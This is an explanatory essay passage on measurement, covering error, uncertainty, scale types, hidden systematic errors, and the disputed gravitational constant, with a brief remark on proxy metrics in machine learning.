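# Measurement as a limited form of knowledge: error, uncertainty and the gap between a metric and what it measures

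## What does a measurement claim?

Measuring a thing means interacting with it to find the value of one of its properties, such as the length of a rod, the general level of prices or a child's reading ability. Metrology, the science of measurement, supplies standard definitions for much of the vocabulary. But in *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eran Tal finds little consensus among philosophers on how to define measurement, what sorts of things people can measure, or which conditions make measuring possible. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a measurement produces a claim about the world and that this claim can be false.

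A measurement claims that a property of an object has a particular value. In the encyclopedia entry *Measurement*, the measurement theorist Luca Mari writes this claim as an equation, such as length(rod a) = 1.234 m, which is informative because it rules out every other value on the scale. An expert's guess can take the same form, and Mari points out that a good expert's opinion may be better than a reading from a cheap instrument. Measuring differs from guessing in its method, whether or not the result is more accurate. A measurer compares the object, directly or through a calibrated instrument, with standards whose values other people have already established, and does so in a way that lets anyone interpret the result alike.

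### From the display to the patient

A nurse puts an electronic thermometer under a patient's tongue, and the display shows 38.2 °C. It is easy to run four things together here:

- The *indication* is the state in which the instrument ends up, in this case the digits on the display. It is a fact about the thermometer.
- The measured value of the probe's temperature is a claim about the metal tip in the patient's mouth.
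- The *measurand*, the quantity that the nurse means to measure, is the patient's core body temperature, the temperature deep inside the trunk.
- What the doctor cares about is whether the patient is ill.

Each step from one of these to the next requires an inference with its own assumptions. The claim the measurer arrives at, "core temperature is 38.2 °C, give or take some amount", is the *measurement outcome*.

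Reading a probe's temperature from a digital thermometer's display requires an inference. The probe's tip contains a small component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. The circuit measures the resistance, and a stored formula converts it into degrees. The inference holds as long as the formula still fits the component, which it may not after years of use or a hard fall. Hardly anyone notices this step, because the manufacturer has built it into the device.

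A thermometer probe needs time to warm to the temperature of the mouth, so fast thermometers predict the final temperature from the start of the rise. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2026), covers these predictive thermometers, with claimed measurement times under 60 seconds for methods such as oral measurement or under five minutes for methods such as armpit measurement. The display may show a temperature that the probe never reached. An earlier standard, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), explains that a laboratory test is not sufficient because the algorithm that adjusts the output depends on characteristics of the patient and the surroundings. Testers must also compare the thermometer with a reference clinical thermometer on a large enough group of people. Even then, a patient whose mouth warms the probe unusually slowly could get a poor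 prediction from a device that passed.

Inferring core temperature from the probe's temperature is less certain. ISO notes that each site on the body has its own temperature, which depends on how heat arises, moves and escapes there. To infer core temperature from the mouth, the nurse needs a relation between the two, and a cold drink or breathing through the mouth will upset it. Measuring can also change the quantity being measured. In the field's official dictionary, the *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) gives the example of a voltmeter that lowers the voltage of the battery it is testing. A cold probe similarly cools the mouth, though the effect is much smaller.

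The quantity being measured can also be vaguely defined. "The length of this steel rod" is definite only at a stated temperature, such as 20 °C, because steel expands as it warms. "Core body temperature" is looser still, because temperatures in the oesophagus, the rectum and the artery to the lungs can differ slightly, and the term doesn't specify which one counts. Metrologists call the spread of values left open by a definition *definitional uncertainty*. The 2017 standard deals with this by requiring a thermometer to measure the temperature of a named body site accurately. That is a sensible choice for a manufacturer, but the clinician still has to infer the core temperature from the temperature at that site.

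Last comes the step from temperature to illness. ISO puts this one modestly: a fever "suggests" that the patient is ill. Someone at 38.2 °C may have been running in the heat, and someone with a serious infection may have a normal temperature after taking paracetamol an hour ago. A better thermometer does nothing for this inference. The doctor strengthens it with other evidence, typically blood pressure and pulse. (For scores that carry the name of an attribute, such as ability or well-being, the corresponding question is one of *validity*.)

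The risk of error also compounds across the three inferences. If each held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in about 86%.

### Error and uncertainty

*Measurement error* is the measured value minus the true value. In this invented example, a technician dips each of two thermometers five times into a water bath measured at 37.5 °C with a far better instrument.

| Thermometer | Readings (°C) | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus 37.5 |
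|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.2, 38.2, 38.1, 38.2, 38.3 | 38.2 | 0.07 | +0.7 |
| B | 37.0, 38.1, 37.6, 36.9, 37.9 | 37.5 | 0.53 | 0.0 |

*Precision* is the closeness of repeated readings to one another, and *accuracy* is closeness to the true value. Thermometer A is precise but inaccurate, while B is accurate on average but imprecise, with single readings as much as 0.6 degrees out. JCGM calls the closeness of a long-run average to a reference value *trueness*, so strictly B has good trueness and poor precision. If a clinic counts 38.0 °C and above as fever, all five of A's readings would have been false alarms, and one of B's.

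A simple model of the readings separates two kinds of error. Write each reading as

reading = T + b + e

where T is the true temperature, b is an offset that every reading shares, and e is a disturbance that changes from one reading to the next and averages zero in the long run. The offset b is *systematic error*, also called bias; the disturbance e is *random error*. When the technician averages n readings, b stays exactly as it was. The random part shrinks: if the disturbances are independent and have standard deviation s, their average has standard deviation s/√n. For B that gives 0.53/√5, or about 0.24 degrees, after five readings and about 0.05 after a hundred. (It also means that B's perfect average in the table owes something to luck.) For A, a hundred readings would pin down the wrong answer to within a hundredth of a degree.

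Precision can be judged without a reference value, but trueness and accuracy can't. *Measurement Across the Sciences*, by Mari, Wilson and Maul, illustrates this with the familiar picture of shots at a target. Without the bullseye, one can still see how tightly the shots cluster, but not whether they are on target. Similarly, without the bath at a known temperature, most people would prefer A because its readings agree, even though agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

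With a real patient there is no bath, so the error is unknown. To calculate it, the nurse would need the value that the thermometer was supposed to supply, and metrologists disagree about whether a single such value always exists. A careful measurer can state the *measurement uncertainty*, which is how far the measurand may reasonably lie from the measured value. A full measurement result includes it, as in "37.5 ± 0.5 °C, with 95% probability".

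A measurement can have a small stated uncertainty and a large error. Error is a difference between two values, regardless of what the measurer knows, while uncertainty depends on her knowledge. The owner of thermometer A, with only five agreeing readings to go on, might state an uncertainty of 0.1 degrees and be wrong by 0.7. If she learned about the offset, she would subtract it and then have to add a component to the uncertainty for how well she knows the offset. Her stated uncertainty could therefore grow as she learned more about the thermometer.

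The exact definition of uncertainty is disputed. For thirty years the standard guide defined it as a parameter that describes the dispersion of the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. A 2023 introduction to the guide instead described it as the remaining doubt about the true value. Mari, Brown and colleagues want to generalise the older definition and keep uncertainty a mathematical quantity (*What is measurement uncertainty?*, 2025). Bich prefers the newer wording, partly because the older definition is hard to distinguish from that of *standard uncertainty*, which is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation (*Measurement uncertainty*, 2025). Both definitions would lead to much the same numbers for the thermometer.

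### The same reading under different models

These assumptions about the probe, the mouth, the offset and the noise form a *model* of the measurement process, a simplified description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings interact. Since the early 2000s, a group of philosophers and metrologists, including Tal and Mari, have put such models at the centre of their account of measurement. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) surveys this work. On this *model-based account*, measurement has two levels, a concrete process that leaves the instrument in some final state and a model of that process that the measurer uses to assign a value to the measurand. The same indications can therefore support different outcomes if the model differs.

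The 38.2 on the display supports different conclusions under different assumptions. A nurse who assumes that the thermometer works properly and that nothing has recently warmed or cooled the patient's mouth concludes that the patient is at 38.2 °C, give or take 0.2, and has a fever. A colleague recognises thermometer A, subtracts the offset and gets 37.5 °C. Someone else remembers that the patient finished a cup of hot tea a few minutes ago, which has warmed the mouth by an unknown amount, and will commit only to a range from 36.5 to 37.5 °C. Statistical assumptions matter in the same way. The figure of 0.24 degrees for the average of B's five readings holds only if the five errors are independent, which they are not if a nurse took the readings within one minute while the probe was still warming up.

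Economic measurement can also depend heavily on such assumptions. In the nineteenth century, William Jevons wanted to know how the value of gold had changed, which nobody can observe directly, so he inferred it from the prices of many goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he needed a causal model, in which the quantity of gold can raise or lower prices, and a statistical model, in which price movements peculiar to particular goods are independent and so cancel in the average. The statistical model applies the assumption of random error to markets. A bad harvest that raised the price of many foods together would have introduced an error like thermometer A's offset, and averaging over more foods would not have removed it.

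Mari holds, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that a result is "meaningful only in the context of a metrological model", but defenders of the account don't let people choose a model just to get the outcome they want. They require that the model's assumptions fit what else people know about the quantity, and that its outcomes agree with those from other instruments, settings and models. The rival explanations of the patient's reading can be tested this way. If the tea is to blame, the reading should fall over the next twenty minutes, whereas if the offset is to blame, a different thermometer should show about 37.5 °C straight away. Such agreement is evidence but not proof, because several instruments can share a bias.

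### Numbers that carry too much

A correct value can still mislead someone who uses it in arithmetic that its scale doesn't support. Celsius is an *interval scale*, which means that equal differences in degrees represent equal differences in temperature, but ratios are not meaningful because the zero is arbitrary. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so it is a *ratio scale*, as are metres and kilograms. In kelvins, the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1.

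Many scores support less than that. JCGM lists a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five as an *ordinal* quantity, meaning that the numbers give an order but their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. People still average such ratings. Suppose two patients on one ward report 1 and 5, an average of 3, and two on another report 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. The second ward seems to be in more pain. If the worst level is labelled 10 instead of 5, the order of the patients stays the same, but the averages become 5.5 and 3.5, and the first ward seems to be in more pain. Which ward has the higher average therefore depends partly on how someone chose to number the levels.

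### When someone acts on the number

Suppose a hospital now rewards its wards for the share of patients whose last reading before discharge is below 38 °C. The reading has become a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. The *true objective*, what the people who set the goal want whether or not anyone can measure it, is that patients recover. Curing infections improves the figure, but so does giving patients paracetamol shortly before the reading, giving them iced water, or taking a second reading whenever the first is high. Each of the last three works by invalidating one of the inferences that made the thermometer informative. The *optimisation pressure* on the figure is how hard the staff search for ways to improve it.

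Machine learning deliberately uses a number to stand in for an objective. A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system to raise a number that somebody has chosen to measure, such as a test score, a count of clicks or a rating from human judges. The adjustment responds to the number itself, and whether it also serves the true objective depends on the same kind of inferences that lead from a display to a diagnosis.

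## Why can no measurement be guaranteed free of error?

Each inference on the way from a display to a diagnosis can fail, and people often sum this up by saying that all measurements contain error. That can mean at least three things:

- Every measurement contains some error.
- Nobody can show that a measurement is free of error.
- Nobody can be certain of any limit on the size of the error.

Not every measurement contains error. A nurse who counts the patients in a six-bed ward and gets five is usually exactly right. With a quantity that varies continuously, such as temperature, an exact result would be a fluke. A thermometer that shows tenths of a degree has no error only if the temperature happens to lie exactly on one of those tenths. This can happen, but nobody would notice. The standard guide to stating uncertainty, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), acknowledges that a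 result can "unknowably" be very close to the value of the measurand.

### Why nobody can show that the error is zero

To show that a measurement's error is zero, someone needs the true value, and needs to get it independently of the measurement in question. Suppose a technician checks a thermometer against a better one and both show 37.500 °C. The second reading is a measurement too. The agreement shows only that the two instruments differ by less than the comparison can resolve, and both may be 0.01 degrees too high. A third thermometer would add evidence, but it would have the same standing as the second. (Whether such checking can ever come to rest is a further problem.)

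Mathematics can sometimes reveal an error without a second instrument. Geometry fixes the sum of a triangle's angles at 180°, so a surveyor who measures the three angles of a triangular field and gets a total of 180.02° knows the error in the sum. But a total of exactly 180° would not show that each angle is right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The 180° also holds only for straight lines on a flat surface. The angles of a large triangle on the Earth's surface add up to more, and finding out whether a particular field is flat enough takes measurement. Any value that comes from theory has the same weakness, because it applies to an idealised object and someone has to establish that the real object is close to the ideal.

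By this argument, we can't prove that a measurement's error is zero, but we can still have good evidence that it is small, which is all a carpenter cutting a shelf needs.

Some limits on the size of an error are certain. A proportion must lie between 0 and 1, so no estimate within that range can be wrong by more than 1. But we learn little from such a limit, and the informative ones depend on assumptions. "37.5 ± 0.5 °C, with 95% probability" holds only if the model of the thermometer is right, and even then there is a one-in-twenty chance of a larger error. As with thermometer A, a small stated uncertainty is, in JCGM's words, "no guarantee" of a small error.

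A wider interval is less likely to miss the true value, but it still can. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a study of how far published measurements disagree, describes a laboratory that reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true figure was about 31. This was presumably a blunder, and JCGM's guide states that measures of uncertainty are not meant to account for blunders in recording or analysing data.

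### Counts, classifications and constants

Small counts come closest to being an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places counts of discrete objects on an *absolute scale*, one whose unit comes with the objects, so there is no unit to calibrate and nothing to round. If two nurses each count five patients, it would be silly to keep doubting the result, but the second count is also a measurement and can also be wrong. Two nurses who work from the same admissions list will both miss a patient who isn't on it. They could also disagree about whether to count someone who has been discharged and is waiting for a taxi. Small counts are reliable because mistakes in them are rare and easy to find, which becomes less true as counts grow into the millions.

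A yes-or-no classification is either right or wrong rather than off by some amount, so its uncertainty takes the form of a probability or a list of alternatives. Bokulich and Parker's *Understanding Data Uncertainty* gives the example of an observer who assigns an insect to one species but notes that it might belong to either of two others. Showing that the first assignment is correct would take another classification, perhaps from the insect's DNA. A classification can still be more reliable than the number behind it. If the threshold for fever is 38.0 °C, a thermometer that reads 0.7 degrees too high will classify a patient at 40 °C correctly, but it will misclassify patients just below the threshold.

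Some constants have no uncertainty because they are now defined rather than measured. Since 1983 the definition of the metre has fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, and since 2019 the definition of the kilogram has fixed the Planck constant in the same way. Bokulich and Parker mention a value stipulated through a measurement standard as a possible exception to the rule that true values are unknowable. But physicists who once timed light over a known length to find its speed can now use the timing only to find the length, and any error in the timing becomes an error in the length.

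In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates a voltage standard against a device whose output depends on a physical constant. If the laboratory expresses the result using a value of that constant adopted by international agreement, the relative uncertainty is 2 parts in 100 million. The uncertainty was 40 parts in 100 million in volts as the unit system then defined them, because nobody knew the constant's value in those units more precisely. The apparatus and readings are the same in both cases. JCGM explains that by using the adopted value, the laboratory in effect changes the measurand to a ratio between the voltage and the adopted standard.

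### Resolution and noise

Metrologists list the known sources of error, with an estimated size for each, in a table called an *uncertainty budget*. Bokulich and Parker print one for measuring a piece of string with a metal tape. The largest entries are 3 mm because the string may not lie straight, 2 mm because it stretches or shrinks, and 2 mm because its ends are frayed. Five smaller entries concern the tape and how someone holds and reads it. The combined uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 4.2 mm. Eliminating all error from the tape and its handling and reading would reduce it only to 4.1 mm.

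One of the small entries is for finite resolution. A display in steps of 0.1 °C shows 38.0 for anything from 37.95 to 38.05. Averaging doesn't help if the temperature is steady and the instrument has very little noise, because every reading is the same. More noise can help, because if readings jump between 38.0 and 38.1, the proportion of each can be used to estimate where the temperature lies between them. Finite resolution also explains why measured equality is only approximate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Rod A can match rod B, and B can match C, while A is visibly longer than C, because two undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one.

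Noise itself has many origins, and engineers can remove some of them with better shielding or steadier mountings. Heat is harder to escape. The charge carriers in a resistor move about randomly because it is warm, which produces a fluctuating voltage between its ends. The typical (root-mean-square) size of this voltage is

V = √(4kTRB)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, R is the resistance in ohms and B is the bandwidth in hertz, the range of frequencies that the circuit lets through. For a resistor of 1 megohm at 300 K and a bandwidth of 10 kilohertz, the product under the root is about 1.66 × 10⁻¹⁰, and V is about 13 microvolts.

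A steady signal of 1 microvolt would disappear in that noise. An engineer could make the noise ten times smaller by either cooling the resistor to 3 K or narrowing the bandwidth to 100 hertz. But a circuit with a narrow bandwidth responds slowly, so the more precise measurement takes longer, as it does when someone averages more readings. Some noise remains in any measurement made above absolute zero and in a finite time.

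Everyday instruments seldom come near this limit. Suppose a clinical thermometer contains a 10-kilohm sensor whose voltage changes by 10 millivolts per degree. Its thermal noise over the same bandwidth is about 1.3 microvolts, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree, which is thousands of times smaller than the scatter of a poor thermometer. Because the noise depends on temperature, physicists have even used it as a thermometer. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012) lists a result of this kind from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a relative uncertainty of 12 parts per million.

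### What the quantum relation limits

The uncertainty relation of quantum mechanics is a different kind of limit. For a particle's position x and momentum p it is

σₓ σₚ ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each σ is the standard deviation of the results that perfect instruments would give. To estimate both, a physicist prepares many particles in the same state, then measures the position of half of them and the momentum of the rest. No state makes both spreads as small as one likes. If the position of an electron has a spread of 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom, its velocity has a spread of at least 580 kilometres per second. For a one-gram weight with a position spread of one nanometre, the minimum is about 5 × 10⁻²³ metres per second, which no laboratory could detect.

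The relation above limits how sharply a state can have both quantities. It is popularly explained by saying that looking at a particle disturbs it, but one measurement can't have disturbed the other in this procedure because nobody measures both quantities on the same particle. Instrument error doesn't explain the relation either, since the instruments are assumed to be perfect. Physicists have derived separate inequalities for error and disturbance, whose form depends on how one defines the two terms. Because the relation doesn't limit how accurately someone can measure position alone, it doesn't establish that every measurement contains error. It bears more on whether there is a definite value to find.

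### Surroundings, corrections and standards

Most instruments respond to more than the quantity they are meant to measure. A steel bar one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree of warming, so a machinist who knows the workshop's temperature only to within half a degree can't correct the bar's length to better than about 6 micrometres. A good thermometer on the wall would reduce this uncertainty, as long as the bar is at the same temperature as the wall.

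Corrections bring errors of their own. A voltmeter, for instance, lowers the voltage it measures. If the source has an internal resistance of 1 megohm and the meter has a resistance of 10 megohms, the reading is 9% too low, and multiplying it by 1.1 corrects it. But the factor of 1.1 comes from measurements of the two resistances. An uncertainty of 1% in the meter's resistance leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1% in the corrected voltage, which is much smaller than the original 9% error but not zero.

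Some errors are corrected only years after the measurement. In 1982 Luther and Towler published a value of the gravitational constant G, which sets the strength of gravity in Newton's law. They hung weights from a thin fibre and timed the weights as they swung round, twisting and untwisting the fibre. Real fibres lose energy as they twist, and their stiffness depends on how slowly they twist, which biases the result. The CODATA survey corrects for this with a formula that Kuroda published in 1995. *Recent measurements of the gravitational constant as a function of time* (2015) reports that a value of G from 2000 also needed a slight correction, because the original analysis had left out a small mass at the top of the fibre.

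An instrument also takes on the errors of whatever it was calibrated against. A hospital may check its thermometers against a reference thermometer, which a laboratory has compared with a better one, and so on up to a national standard. JCGM points out that a random error at one stage can become systematic at the next. Suppose the laboratory calibrates the reference thermometer using a single noisy reading that is 0.05 degrees too high. The error is random, and on another day the reading might have been 0.05 too low. But once the laboratory writes it into the calibration certificate, every thermometer in the hospital shares the error, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

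### Effects nobody has thought of

An uncertainty budget can include only the sources of error that somebody has recognised. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos, which are very light particles, travelling from CERN near Geneva to a laboratory in central Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would. As Bokulich and Parker recount, the team had listed every source of error it knew and arrived at uncertainties of 6.9 nanoseconds for random effects and 7.4 for systematic ones. The discrepancy was six times the combined uncertainty. The main cause turned out to be an optical fibre that wasn't fully screwed in, and a clock had also drifted.

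Almost no physicist had believed the result, because it contradicted relativity. They could tell that something was probably wrong without knowing what it was. But if the same loose fibre had shifted a result towards the expected value, or had affected a quantity about which nobody had expectations, physicists would have had much less reason to look for a fault.

Experimenters search for such effects by varying the time, the place, the instruments or anything else that might matter and seeing whether the result changes. Bailey explains that this can fail because nobody can vary everything at once, and an effect that stays the same throughout remains hidden. At LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, nobody realised for the first five years that current leaking from the local railway's rails was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and affecting measurements of a particle's mass. At NIST,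 several measurements of radioactive half-lives disagreed with those from elsewhere for years before staff found that a ring for positioning samples had been slipping for 35 years, so slowly that two readings a week apart would have agreed very well.

### Stated uncertainties and later results

These stories could be rare exceptions, remembered because they are good stories. To find out how often stated uncertainties are too small, we have to compare many published results with later, better values or with one another. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, gave one reason to expect them to be too small. A laboratory often bases its error estimate on a series of its own observations under carefully controlled conditions. The spread of that series reflects only what varies within the laboratory, so the estimate leaves out errors that stay the same there but differ elsewhere.

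In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones, and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They likened this to the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate quantities. In a 1969 study, Alpert and Raiffa collected ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but only a third did (recounted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, 2025).

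The similarity suggests, but doesn't show, that physicists are overconfident for the same reasons as people answering a quiz. Physicists also see each other's results. *Escape from Zanzibar*, a philosophical study of precision, reports that measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 agreed well with one another and converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's. One explanation is the *bandwagon effect*, in which physicists who get an unexpected value look for mistakes, while those who get the expected one stop and publish. Published values then agree better than independent measurements would, and readers may mistake the agreement for accuracy.

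### Forty-one thousand measurements

Bailey's study is much larger, covering about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five measurements that seemed to be independent and had clearly stated uncertainties. The medical results came from Cochrane collaboration reviews, which pool clinical trials, and the particle and nuclear physics results from standard reference tables. Bailey also included comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or the mercury in a fish, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results.

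For each pair of measurements of one quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one study reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the difference is 20 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so z is 20/5 = 4. You can use this method without knowing the true value, since two results that lie far apart can't both be nearly right. But it can only reveal disagreement, so it misses any error that all the studies share.

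If the stated uncertainties were accurate and the errors followed a normal distribution, z would exceed 5 about once in 1.75 million pairs.

| Data | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |

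Disagreements above 2 are between three and eight times as common as they would be under a normal distribution, and those above 5 are tens or hundreds of thousands of times as common. Errors like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Student-t distributions fitted the data best. They resemble the normal curve in the middle but fall off much more slowly. For large z, the chance of exceeding z falls roughly as 1/z^ν, where ν is a parameter that was between about 1.6 and 3.3 for most of the data. Doubling z from 5 to 10 divides the chance by about four when ν is 2, but by more than 10¹⁶ under a normal distribution.

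Most stated uncertainties must be roughly the right size, while a minority are wrong by a lot. If all the laboratories understated their uncertainties by the same factor, the curve would be wider but have the same shape. That factor would have to be about 3.2 to produce the 12% in the first row, and only 0.2% of the pairs should then have exceeded 10, but 4.2% did.

Publication habits don't explain the tails either. A preference for striking results could produce many false findings at two or three standard deviations, but if errors were normally distributed, researchers would have to discard more than a million results to get one beyond five. The tails were heaviest in the comparisons between laboratories, where there was no expected answer to favour. If anything, publication habits probably make the record look better than it is, because authors, referees and editors scrutinise bizarre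 results more closely. Bailey found a trace of the bandwagon effect in physics, where measurements made close together in time agreed better than those made far apart, but he found no such pattern in the medical data.

Some of the disagreement may come from studies measuring somewhat different things rather than from error. In the medical example with the most inconsistent results, the trials compared fever rates after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, but they differed in their populations and in how they defined minor side effects. This explanation is weaker for laboratories that received parts of the same sample.

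Bailey's explanation is that experimenters' checks catch most large errors but not all of them. If large hidden errors are rare but not extremely rare, and each result goes through only a few independent checks, the errors that remain undetected have about the distribution he found. The first assumption rests partly on an analogy with software faults, power cuts and nuclear accidents, whose sizes also have heavy tails. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't test it. The second assumption, that good checks are scarce, fits results from six leading national laboratories that share methods and compare results regularly. Their measurements of physical standards such as mass and length had much lighter tails, with ν near 10. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, ν was only about 2, so skill alone can't explain the lighter tails. Shared methods may also have produced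 some of the agreement on physical standards by giving the laboratories the same errors.

### The gravitational constant

Bailey's small set of fundamental constants also had very heavy tails, partly because of G, the gravitational constant. Removing G raised ν from 1.8 to 3.2. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value of G that differed from the accepted one by fifty times the stated uncertainty. The team took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible but mistaken assumption about the part of the apparatus that exerted an electrical force.

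Gravity between objects that fit in a laboratory is so weak that almost any stray force can be about as strong as it. In 2018, CODATA recommended a value for the gravitational constant of (6.67430 ± 0.00015) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² (quoted in Grégis, 2022, *On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement*). This value comes from sixteen determinations that disagree. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculated that the sum of their squared deviations from a common value was 196, when it should have been about 15. Making the sixteen results consistent would require multiplying all their uncertainties by about 3.5. CODATA multiplies them by 3.9, so that no result lies more than two of its enlarged uncertainties from the recommended value.

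Two of the highest values of the gravitational constant came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. Its researchers used two methods on each of two instruments, and the results agreed within their uncertainties but were well above those from other laboratories, according to *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*. In 2016 they shipped the second instrument to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger's team spent ten years repeating the measurement.

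The instrument is a *torsion balance*, in which four outer masses pull on four smaller ones that hang from a thin metal strip. In one mode, the strip twists freely and the researchers measure the angle. In the other, they apply a voltage that stops the strip from twisting and calculate the force from the voltage. To avoid steering the result towards the French one, Schlamminger had a colleague subtract a secret number from some of the recorded masses and seal the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, NIST reports, but realised in time that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure.

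He opened it in July 2024, and the team published its result in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the value as (6.67387 ± 0.00038) × 10⁻¹¹. This is 0.0235% below the French result, which came from largely the same apparatus, and the gap is about four times NIST's own uncertainty. It is only 0.006% below the recommended value, a gap about as large as the combined uncertainty of the two. The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) on NIST's website gives a different value, (6.67366 ± 0.00020) × 10⁻¹¹.

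If gravity varied from place to place or from year to year, laboratories could disagree without anyone having made a mistake. NIST considers an overlooked experimental error more likely, and its own data support this. The team measured G with both copper and sapphire masses, in both modes, and Kumar found that the four results scatter about 2.9 times as much as their stated uncertainties allow. A change in gravity between Paris and Maryland can't explain a disagreement within one instrument. The two modes differed by about 1.9 trillionths of a newton-metre of twisting force with either material, even though the total force was less than half as large with sapphire. An unwanted constant force would produce this pattern, whereas an error in the scale of the measurement should have changed with the total. Kumar had only four differences and treated their errors as independent, so the constant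 force is still only a possible explanation for the next experiment to test.

In applying its factor of 3.9, CODATA admitted that the uncertainty budgets had left something out, and it could do so only because it had sixteen results to compare. A team publishing the first measurement of something has no other results to compare with its own. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether stated uncertainties should favour safety over precision in such circumstances. An interval wide enough to be safe may be too wide to expose a conflict with theory or with another laboratory, and people find hidden errors through such conflicts. How wide a safe interval must be depends heavily on the field. In Bailey's data, covering 95% of disagreements took 3.5 combined uncertainties in medicine and 9 in the comparisons between laboratories, compared with about 2 for a normal distribution.

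## Is there a true value for a measurement to miss?

The sixteen results for the gravitational constant disagree, but the physicists who obtained them all assume that the constant has a single true value. It is less obvious that a patient has one core temperature or that a table has one length. If a quantity has no single true value, error cannot be defined as measured value minus true value, and it becomes hard to say what would make a measurement wrong.

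### Error as distance from the truth

On the *error view*, a quantity has one true value, and error is the distance from it. The earlier thermometer model, reading = T + b + e, makes this assumption by including a single T. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, explain where the assumption comes from. A technician who measures a steel gauge ten times in ten minutes gets slightly different readings. Nothing she knows about steel suggests that the gauge changed, so she supposes that its length stayed the same and that something disturbed the readings. The true value and the errors are both theoretical ideas that she brings to the data to explain the scatter.

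The best argument for the error view comes from probability. Willink, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability*, points out that a probability must be the probability of something definite. A temperature might be reported as "37.5 ± 0.5 °C, with 95% probability". In classical statistics, 95% is how often intervals constructed in this way would contain the true temperature. In Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, it is how strongly the measurer should believe that the true temperature lies in this interval. If there is no true temperature, neither interpretation means anything. Someone who gives up true values must therefore give up these calculations or calculate probabilities only for future readings.

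Willink requires only a *target value*, a unique ideal result that the measurer can define, even if nature doesn't supply one. If a patient's temperature varies over an hour, the nurse can aim for the hour's average or for the temperature at noon. If every value in some range fits the definition, she can aim for the midpoint. Error is then well defined as the estimate minus the target, but somebody has to choose the target, and two people may choose differently.

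### Uncertainty without a true value

The *uncertainty view* leaves the true value out, because nobody can check a result against a value they don't already know. The standard *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) of 1993 follows this view in defining uncertainty by the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. In a passage that Mari and colleagues quote, the GUM says that this approach "uncouples" uncertainty from the "unknowable quantities" of true value and error. The nurse then reports what her evidence entitles her to believe, and makes no claim about how far her result is from the true value.

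The drafters also had a practical motive. Suppose a certificate guarantees the length of a standard gauge only to within 0.3 micrometres either way. The gauge's offset is fixed, so repeated readings can't reveal it, and classical statistics gives it no probability. Laboratories therefore had to report two figures, one for the scatter of their readings and one for the limits of the systematic error. Under the GUM, a technician can treat every length within the limits as equally believable, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3/√3, or about 0.17 micrometres. If scatter contributes 0.10 micrometres, the combined figure is √(0.17² + 0.10²), or about 0.20 micrometres. Critics objected that this combines a figure based on the frequency of readings with one based on strength of belief. De Courtenay and Grégis report that many metrologists responded by treating both as expressions of belief.

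The uncertainty view has trouble expressing what was wrong with thermometer A's readings. Its owner's stated uncertainty of 0.1 degrees was reasonable on her evidence, but she was still 0.7 degrees out. De Courtenay and Grégis want to keep the true value as a *regulative idea*, an aim that guides an activity even though nobody can confirm having reached it. They read "reading = true value + error" as an instruction to look for whatever disturbed the reading and correct it. A defender of the uncertainty view could reply that different values become reasonable once the owner learns about the offset. This explains the correction, but not why she should have looked for an offset when her readings agreed so well.

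### How long is a table?

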